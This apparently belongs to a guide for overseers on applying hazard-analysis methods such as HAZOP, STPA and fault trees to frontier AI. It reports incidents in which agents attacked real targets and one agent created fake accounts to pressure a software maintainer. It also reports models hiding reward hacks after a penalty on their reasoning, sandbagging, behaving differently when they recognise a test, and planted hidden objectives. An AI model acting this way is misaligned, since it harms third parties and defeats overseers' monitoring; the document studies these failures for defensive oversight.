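Models should not decide which hazards to discard. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazards from cars that accelerate unexpectedly. The models were good at naming the people at risk but often missed important details of the traffic situation. They rated 15% of the hazards that needed special safety measures as not needing any, and this rose to 41% when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. The models in the radiotherapy study made the opposite error, rating severity at 7.3 out of 10 on average where the experts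 gave 4.1.

Many of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better. Tetteh and colleagues asked models to analyse the researchers' own analysis tool and counted how many of its 21 main design principles the models recovered. A stronger pair of models recovered 18, and a weaker pair recovered 12.

Even good models may be too similar to serve as separate teams. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that models tended to list the same limitations of cancer research papers as one another, while experts' lists differed and complemented each other. Three models that agree about hazards could therefore produce a very low capture-recapture estimate of how many remain unfound, while all missing the same ones. Merging their lists and counting them as one analyst is safer.

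### Using the developer's own model

The invented company's staff may have used the company's own model to draft their hazard list. If so, an overseer who asked that model for a second list would tend to get the same hazards and the same omissions, and the large overlap would make the staff's list look nearly complete.

When acting as a judge, the model may also rate the output of related models too highly, which researchers call *same-family preference*. Wu and colleagues checked for this by having a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 score the output of other Qwen models. The two judges agreed with human experts about equally well, so any effect was small in that case. It might be larger when a model reviews its own developer's safety case, because that task is less clear-cut.

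A more serious problem is that the review is partly about whether this model can be trusted. If it has aims its developers did not intend, it might leave out the hazards that would reveal them. The company also controls the model's instructions and may be able to read the overseer's questions before the overseer is ready to ask them openly.

A model from another company avoids some of these problems, and running it on the overseer's own computers also keeps the questions private. The model may still have learned from much of the same text as the developer's model, so some blind spots will remain. As with the human reviewers, the overseer should give it the plain description of the product but not the developer's hazard list.

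## Can these methods find misalignment?

An overseer can easily add "the assistant pursues aims that the company did not intend" to a list of hazards. A HAZOP or STPA team can then work out how such an assistant might get past the staff and what harm it could do. But a process diagram doesn't show whether this particular assistant has such aims. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent". It explains that these tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave, whereas capability tests only have to establish what it can do.

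### Four assumptions that a trained model breaks

The older methods worked well on machines that failed when a part broke. Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the prompts for loss of control, point out that these machines mostly behaved predictably and did not learn, and that engineers had explicitly programmed many of their objectives.

**A known design intent.** Carlucci and colleagues passed over HAZOP partly because nobody chose a job for each number inside a model. They also objected that it does not allow for an adversary. A company can state an intent for the model's behaviour as a whole, but people may then disagree about which departures from it matter. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, when somebody could foresee a certain number of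 deaths, or only if the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. For an overseer who wrote down the losses first, a workable answer is that a wrong goal matters if it can lead to one of them.

An analyst using FMEA needs a list of components. The company can list its filters, accounts and monitoring tools, but an unwanted aim is not a separate component on a diagram. It may be spread across billions of numbers that also produce the assistant's useful behavior. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI might create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it, in which case there would be no failure to list.

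A misaligned model might behave well when it detects monitoring and badly when it does not, unlike a corroded pipe, which leaks whether or not anyone is looking. FRAM is especially weak at finding this kind of failure because it assumes good faith. Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns with it, but none requires a model that plans against its overseers, so we can't learn anything about such a model from them. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little in how it performs, and Carlucci and colleagues had to set this assumption aside for an AI agent.

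*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes a similar limit in safety assurance as a whole. Long, a PhD student among the safety engineers at the University of York, explains that these engineers' arguments usually cover harm from a system's intended use and leave out adversarial use. This is reasonable when the adversary is a burglar or a hacker, because a separate security team can handle them. A misaligned model would be an adversary inside the system, using access that the company gave it for its work.

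**A stable boundary.** Engineers also limit a safety argument to stated operating conditions, as when a lift manufacturer promises that a lift is safe for up to eight people. A general-purpose assistant is hard to limit this way because customers give it tasks that nobody listed, and it can change its own surroundings by writing software and connecting to other computers. Widening the boundary to include all of this does not solve the problem because, as Long warns, the developer would then have to answer for things it cannot control.

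Sometimes everyone is wrong about where the boundary is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the tests connected.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. This search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, which contained the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Like the warfarin clinic's diagram, the first search could not reveal problems outside its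 scope.

An overseer could have found the open connection by asking someone to try to open a public website from a computer inside the test. A diagram would not have shown it, because the people who drew the diagram believed the connection was closed.

Long argues more broadly that anyone who applies safety engineering to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into hard scientific problems. Researchers already study these problems as *agent foundations*, roughly the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. If Long is right, a better workshop will not settle whether a model is aligned.

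### Analysing outcomes without knowing the cause

A fire officer can check that people can leave a building without knowing what might start a fire. Similarly, an overseer can ask what would happen if the hospital's agent tried to send patients' records to a stranger, without knowing why it would try. The cause might be a hidden instruction in an email, a programming error or an unwanted aim, but the harm to patients would be the same. The same limit on the agent's access could protect them in all three cases.

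The best defence of using the older methods on AI is that they can find weaknesses in the company that would make any misalignment more dangerous. The evidence partly supports this. Carlucci and colleagues found slow interventions, unassigned responsibilities and safeguards that loosen over time, none of which would show up in a test of the model alone.

An overseer can also examine the decisions that shaped the model. Feakins and colleagues object that many proposed safety cases for frontier AI amount to arguing that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it when it was ready for release. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, with tests such as firing birds at an engine being only one step. At the invented company, an overseer could ask what behaviour the training team rewarded in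 the months before the cyber team began work, which worrying results it saw, and what it changed in response.

Feakins and colleagues also cite research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used a training technique to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as a *residual risk*, the risk left after every reduction. An overseer can ask who accepted it and why. Because the percentages come from particular tests, the overseer can also ask how well they apply to customers' work.

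The fire officer's approach has a serious limit, because a safeguard that works against accidents may fail against a deliberate opponent. Suppose two reviewers check every change that the assistant makes to a piece of software. Each misses 10% of faulty changes, and their mistakes are independent. The share of accidental faults that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. But a misaligned assistant need not make faults at random. If it could work out which kinds of fault both reviewers miss, it could make only those, and nearly all of them would get through. A company's record of catching honest mistakes therefore overstates how well it would catch sabotage, which is one reason DeepMind tried to show that its model lacked the necessary stealth.

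Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further and argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If this were true, hazard identification would still be useful, because an overseer needs only one good reason to restrict a release. But the company could not treat an overseer's failure to find such a reason as proof that its model is aligned.

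### Searching for an aim that somebody planted

AISI wrote in 2024 that a search that finds no problems is trustworthy evidence only if there is a separate argument that the search was reliable. Its example was a *red team*, a group that tries to break a system's safeguards, which has to be capable and motivated. One way to test a search is an *auditing game*, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, then see whether people who do not know the aim can find it. This is the same idea as planting hazards in a process description.

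In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about invented flaws in the programs that score answers during training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from these programs. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

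Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour in a model and explain its cause. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and training data, and all three found the aim behind the behaviour. They searched the training data, used tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, and tried to trick the model into revealing its aim. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, much as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

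The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. All the teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, whereas an overseer does not know whether there is anything to find.

Automated searches have done less well. In July 2025 Bricken, Wang and colleagues described an AI agent that played the same game in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. A single investigation found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Suppose an overseer runs the combined version on a new model and it finds nothing. If the model has a similar aim, this would happen 58% of the time. If there is no aim and the agent never raises false alarms, it would always happen.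 By the measure used earlier for test results, finding nothing is worth

(1 − 0.58) / (1 + 0.58) ≈ 0.27

on a scale from 0 to 1. Newer agents may well be better, but an overseer can ask for the same two figures, how often the agent finds a planted aim and how often it reports one that is not there.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, has been even harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities on certain tasks. The other team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on correct answers often brought out the hidden ability, but it could also improve an honest model, making it look as if it had been sandbagging.

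None of these searchers used guide words or STPA. But a team of AI researchers could not find a planted aim by sending the model messages for three days, so a board member with a process diagram almost certainly would not find one either. An overseer should therefore ask who outside the company has searched the model for unwanted aims, and whether they had the training data.

### An exercise: Google's penalty on written reasoning

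Two incidents from 2026 give some idea of what the methods can contribute instead. For each one, the author started from a plain description of the process, applied the guide words and the four ways a control action can be unsafe, and asked whether the hazard would have come up. Nobody at Google or AISI took part in this exercise.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's reasoning.

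Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small, and no production model came from it. Hacking-related words became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention fewer of its hacks.

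Suppose the signs of hacking rise in line with the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

Anyone who judged the model by how often it wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement while the number of hidden hacks roughly quadrupled.

Suppose the plain description is "The scoring program lowers the score when the model takes a shortcut. Staff read the model's reasoning to check for shortcuts." The guide word AS WELL AS suggests a penalty on the reasoning as well as on the answer. OTHER THAN suggests a penalty for mentioning a shortcut instead of for taking one. An STPA analyst would find the same problem by noticing that the reasoning is feedback to the staff and that the penalty changes it. The analyst would record that the scoring program penalizes text that staff rely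 on, and that the hazard is staff believing the model takes fewer shortcuts than it does.

A hospital manager could predict that if nurses lose pay whenever they report a mistake, they will report fewer mistakes without necessarily making fewer.

So the methods would probably have raised this hazard, provided the description mentioned both the penalty and the people reading the reasoning. If it said only "we train the model to avoid shortcuts", the team would have had nothing to apply the guide word AS WELL AS to. Somebody would still have had to check the software, because Google's stated practice is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and here the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. It would therefore be useful to ask the company for a sample of the exact text its scoring program receives.

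### The same exercise on AISI's July test

In July 2026 AISI tested whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, intended to show the most the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which counts 19 such actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

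AISI (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The plain description might be: "Staff give the agent its task. The agent attacks the simulated network. Staff stop the test if something goes wrong." Several prompts lead directly to what happened.

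| Step | Prompt | What could go wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task | PART OF | The agent learns its goal but not its limits | Nobody explicitly told the agents what they must not do online |
| Attack the simulated network | OTHER THAN | The agent attacks a real target | Agents did this in 10 of the 122 attempts |
| Stop the test | Too late (STPA) | Staff stop the agent after it has acted against real people | Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, the last day of the activity |

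Out-Law, a legal news service, lists the missing instructions among five factors that AISI thought might have contributed. As for the late halt, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's future tests will have real-time monitoring and finer control over network access. An STPA of the decision to stop the test would have led to the same two recommendations.

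Raising the hazard might not have prevented the incident. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, so it must have known that the agents could reach outside computers. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it had not anticipated how severe their behaviour would be. A HAZOP team in June might have written down "attacks a real target", noted that the task concerned only the simulated network, and moved on. The team would then have been relying on the agent to stay within its task.

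A leader could have exposed this by asking, "Which safeguard are you relying on?" The leader could then ask what would stop the agent if it ignored the task. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An overseer can insist on this without having a view on the model's aims.

A rehearsal would also have been informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. If it had behaved the same way in a closed copy of the test, the chance of seeing this at least once in ten runs would have been

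1 − (34/43)^10 ≈ 0.90

assuming that the runs were independent. An overseer could have asked for those ten runs, and for a list of everything the agent tried to contact, before anyone opened the connection.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Hindsight makes both results look better than they should, as it does with the questions about the Nimrod and the 737 MAX. The invented company's tables include an agent that reaches computers outside the test, but that example dates from after July 2026, so the match is not evidence that the methods work.

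However, there was a warning in July. According to iTnews, AISI compared its incident to one that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, four days before AISI's began. An overseer who checked the hazard list against recent incidents could have raised the question that week, without guide words.

A fairer experiment would use descriptions of perhaps 20 tests and training runs, only some of which had gone wrong. People who had not heard of the incidents would apply the guide words, and researchers would count the real hazards and false alarms these people reported. Until someone does this, the two cases are reasonable evidence that the prompts can lead people to such hazards, but not that ordinary teams would notice them.

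The exercise also leaves out investigators' most important finding about Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI adds that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

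A team using guide words could have listed "the agent wrongly concludes that a real person is simulated" as a possible cause, but only experiments on the model could show that this happened often and that correcting the mistake did not help.

### When a model recognises a test

Suppose the overseer sends the invented company a good challenge, which is to show that the assistant does not copy passwords when it believes nobody is watching. The company replies with 100 test runs in which the assistant copied none. Suppose also that the assistant is misaligned and would copy passwords in 5% of ordinary runs. If it cannot tell a test from real work, the probability that it passes all 100 runs by luck is only about 0.006. The result is then worth 0.99 on the earlier scale, the same as 100 failed attempts to break into the practice network.

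Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests contain a clue, such as an implausible customer name that appears in every run, and that the assistant behaves perfectly once it notices. The probability of passing becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.006 ≈ 0.30

and the value of the result falls to about 0.54. Running the test 1,000 times would hardly help, because the same clue would be there each time. It would be different if each run had its own separate 30% chance of giving itself away. The assistant would then copy passwords in 3.5% of runs and pass all 100 only about 3% of the time. An overseer who knows nothing about models can therefore ask a useful question: what do all your tests have in common that real work does not?

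Models often suspect that they are being tested. Failure First, a website that analysed Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% for cases in which the model seemed aware that it was being tested but did not write this. The figure is second-hand, but it shows why reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule out such suspicion.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes improvement hard to interpret. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the replayed incident, but more often wrote that somebody was testing them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the change. Both could have contributed. Since two organisations with this much expertise and access disagree,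 an overseer should not treat the lower attack rate by itself as an answer to the challenge.

A company may also excuse a bad result by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. This seems right, because a model that treats people badly when it thinks they are imaginary is dangerous if it is mistaken. Mythos 5, for example, wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

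A model that deliberately underperforms gets a misleadingly low score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. An overseer who sees a low score on such tasks has to ask whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed, and the company may be unable to tell. The model's written reasoning might help, but some models can control what they write there. Cheng says Gemini 3.1 Pro was especially good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

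Evidence from ordinary use avoids some of these problems, because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. An overseer can ask for a similar period of limited, monitored use before a wide release. But any harm during this period is real, so the limits on access have to be in place before it starts.

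An overseer can find questions to put to a developer just by comparing headings in a report's table of contents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a heading for "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not in its assessment of cybersecurity risks. Google may have covered the subject elsewhere, for example under elicitation, and an overseer can ask where.

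## Can these methods find dangerous capabilities?

Suppose the cyber team reports that the invented company's assistant could not break into the practice network. Before relying on this result, an overseer has to question the assumptions that breaking into networks is the right ability to test, that the practice network is a fair test of it, and that the team got the best performance the assistant can give. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) say that any capability evaluation rests on assumptions like these. They argue that regulators should make developers state and justify each one, and should halt development when a developer cannot.

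A structured method helps a lot in choosing which abilities to test, somewhat in making the test fair, and very little in getting the model to perform at its best.

| Question | What a structured method adds | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Which abilities should the company test? | A list of the steps that lead to a loss, with the untested ones marked | Knowing which steps are hard and what other routes exist |
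| Does the test measure the ability? | A search for ways to cause the loss without passing the test | Judging how closely the test resembles real work in biology or network security |
| Did the team draw out the best performance? | Questions about attempts, tools and time | Building better tools for the model, or training it further, and testing again |

### Working backwards from a loss

Fault trees, used earlier to show why a car will not start, can also help an analyst find untested abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the analyst starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

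One loss on the overseer's list is that essential services stop working because someone used the assistant to attack them. The overseer works backwards from this loss, asking what must have happened just before each step, until they reach steps the assistant might help with. A plain description of each step is enough, because details of how to carry it out would add nothing to the analysis and would make the record dangerous to keep.

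| What must happen | How the assistant might help | The company's test |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker chooses a target and studies it | Collects and sorts public information | None |
| The attacker gets in through a software flaw | Finds the flaw | Practice network |
| Or the attacker gets in by deceiving an employee | Writes a convincing message | None |
| The attacker reaches the computers that run the service | Plans the route and avoids notice | Practice network, but with nobody guarding it |
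| The attacker stops the service | Explains unfamiliar equipment | None |
| The service stays down | Anticipates the operators' repairs | None |

The attacker needs only one of the two ways in. Suppose that, with the assistant's help, the software flaw works 5% of the time and the deceptive message 30% of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least one works is

0.05 + 0.30 − 0.05 × 0.30 ≈ 0.34

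The cyber team tested only the software route and would report 5%. If the later steps are equally likely to succeed by either route, a complete attack is nearly seven times as likely as the team's result suggests.

An untested step is not always a serious gap. If attackers already succeed at a step 85% of the time without AI, even a perfect assistant can only raise that to 100%. The most important steps are those where people usually fail or spend most of their effort, and an overseer needs a security specialist to identify them. The specialist may also know of attack routes that the overseer has left out.

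The same exercise is less reliable when the model itself is the attacker. An overseer can write down that the model would need access, a way to avoid notice, and a way to continue after staff tried to stop it. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model may see routes that people do not, and may succeed without the skills a human attacker would need. They think developers might be able to justify a claim to have covered the routes open to human attackers, if they work with experts on what such attackers can do. They think that claim is much harder to justify for a model acting by itself.

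### Putting numbers on the steps

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has turned this kind of analysis into calculations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. In each one, they estimate

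expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 12 attempts, 3% and $600,000, the expected harm rises to about $26 million a year, although no single figure has grown by more than half. These numbers are invented, but Murray and colleagues likewise found that no single factor consistently drove the increase in risk.

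The formula is useful to an overseer even without numbers. The practice network provides evidence about an attack's chance of success but not about how many more people would attempt one. An assistant that adds nothing to an expert's skill could still do harm by letting thousands of beginners try.

Filling in the numbers takes a lot of work. For a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help, and nine agreed. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. They then discussed their answers and made all the estimates again, for a total of about 900 for one kind of attack. Each level of ability was represented by tasks from two public hacking tests, so the experts also had to judge what success on an exercise implies about real crime.

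The figures for attacks without AI are also poorly supported, because criminals do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

To cover the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers attribute the decreases in the other two partly to the way the language model narrowed its ranges.

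Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which measure AI as it stood in October 2025. Their more lasting contribution is a way to make disagreements specific. A company and an overseer who disagree about whether a release is safe can find out whether they differ over the number of attackers or the chance of success, then look for evidence on that.

For loss of control, a reply in the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a more qualitative approach.

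### How much the published lists leave out

After working backwards from the losses, an overseer can check the result against other people's lists. The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database first compiled from existing classifications of AI risk (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Risk Repository*). The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into 24 categories.

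The average document covers eight of the 24 categories. The narrowest covers one and the broadest 20. Only 7% of the documents include risks from several AI systems interacting. When the repository held about 700 risks, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough document missed about 30%. The broadest document now misses four of the 24 categories, or 17%. The best lists may have improved, but a larger collection is also more likely to contain an unusually broad one.

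These figures overstate how complete the lists are, because a risk missing from all 74 documents is in neither the lists nor the total. On the other hand, some of the documents cover only language models and may not have been intended to be comprehensive.

The categories are also coarse. The dangerous capabilities category includes weapons development, persuasion, hacking, AI research and self-proliferation, so a document could cover it while mentioning only one of these. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that the repository does not show how to measure any of its risks. The repository works best as a prompt for missing topics after the overseer has finished their own list. One way to use it, described in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), is to match each risk that a developer prioritises to a category and see which categories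 remain empty.

Developers' lists overlap considerably. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) names three areas of emerging agreement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation. If a developer lists only the first three, the overseer can ask who decided to leave out manipulation and why.

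### How much the public tests cover

A capability may be widely recognised as dangerous and still have no good test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies from the Code of Practice. A language model matched the questions to these categories, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample. Almost none of the questions tested some of the most dangerous capabilities.

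| Capability | Questions |
|---|---|
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

This is strong evidence about general benchmarks but much weaker evidence about dangerous-capability testing as a whole. The six benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, social bias and common sense, and were not designed to detect weapons skills. Prandi and colleagues' survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a specialist biology test, but that test is not among the six. *BioTIER* (2026) cites several more, including one from 2025 on virology and one from June 2026 that tests AI agents on biology tasks.

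The large numbers in the study are as misleading as the small ones. It counts 88% of the questions as related to harmful manipulation, but most of these are exam questions, included because a wrong answer is a false statement that could mislead people. Most of the questions on misalignment test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. An overseer who hears that a company asked 10,000 questions about a risk should ask to read ten of them to check whether they test for that risk.

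By 2026 researchers had gathered more relevant tests, but these mostly measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main risks and tested 18 models. They acknowledge that coverage is uneven and that some harms may be missing. Models get a higher basic score for behaving safely, so a skilled model that refuses to help can score as well as one that lacks the skill.

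Their website lets users choose how much a model's general ability counts against it. A model with a safety score of 90 and an ability score of 60 gets 90 overall if ability does not count, 60 if the two count equally, and 40 if only ability counts. Of 21 users surveyed, 20 said they understood what the scores represent, but only 10 said they understood what the scores do not represent.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents. They found that the number of tests on a risk often overstates how deeply it has been examined, and that researchers test outside threats, such as malicious instructions, more than problems within the agent. They also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, and the rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The tests could still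 be sound, because a model can be good at refusing criminals and bad at noticing a hidden instruction in an email. But when rankings differ this much, a company that chooses its own benchmark can pick one that makes its model look safer.

### What Gray Swan's tracker includes

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website from the security company Gray Swan, had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. It groups catastrophic risks under four headings: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no catastrophic-risk heading for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons, although "Security" is one of its headings for less severe risks.

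Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how often a *jailbreak*, a message designed to get round a model's safeguards, gets help with weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. An overseer cannot learn from these rates how useful the model's help would be, because even a highly capable model would score 0% if its safeguards were perfect.

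The figures also describe a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would get through with probability

1 − 0.971^50 ≈ 0.77

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and some requests may never work. An overseer can ask the company for its own figure after 50 attempts by the same person.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private so developers cannot train models on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from checking what the questions cover. A regulator could ask to see a sample in confidence.

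### Whether a failed test means a missing ability

Companies cannot ask a model to carry out a real attack, so they use a *proxy task*, a safer exercise that stands in for the attack. Barnett and Thiergart explain that failure on a proxy is reassuring only if anyone able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. The practice network does not meet this condition, because an assistant could fail there and still write the message that deceives an employee. An overseer can use the fault tree to look for other ways a model could do the dangerous task despite failing the proxy.

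Other weaknesses take more expertise to judge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice tests will misrepresent what models know about dangerous subjects, but leaves testing this prediction to future work. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A board member can at least ask for the margin of error on any score close to a threshold.

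Elicitation can matter more than which model the company tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on certain tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version. It concludes that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't specify the elicitation is only a claim about one testing set-up.

To test whether people could misuse a model, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than users will have, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further. If the testers still can't draw out a dangerous capability, ordinary users probably won't either. This safety margin disappears if the company publishes the model's internal numbers, because outsiders can then retrain it and have years to improve on the testers' methods. To test whether the model could cause harm acting alone, testers would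 need to get close to the limit of what it can do, and nobody knows how to show that they have. This is even harder if the model deliberately underperforms.

### Abilities that came to light later

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to control its written reasoning is a clear recent example. No test for it existed when the model was released. Better elicitation would not have helped, since the ability was missing from the list of abilities to test. Someone working backwards from "the model hides a harmful plan from staff who read its reasoning" could have added it, though a specialist would still have had to build the test.

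Getting past refusals can also reveal more of what a model can do. Li and colleagues report that, on a 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when researchers simply asked and 73% when they added a standard jailbreak. A company that tested only with plain requests would have underestimated what a determined user could get the model to do.

Better tools can have a similar effect. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a December 2025 study with Stanford in which purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at testing the security of real computer networks. The summary does not show that earlier tests missed this ability. But if a company reports that its model does this work poorly, the overseer should ask whether the testers built an agent of this kind or just gave the model a prompt.

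High scores can be ambiguous too. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or the benchmarks missed an important difference.

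### Predicting the next model

Companies also test today's model to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for *precursor* abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice, including that the dangerous ability cannot arise without the precursor, that the gap between the two is long enough for someone to notice, and that forecasts are accurate. In 2024 they wrote that forecasters had no track record.

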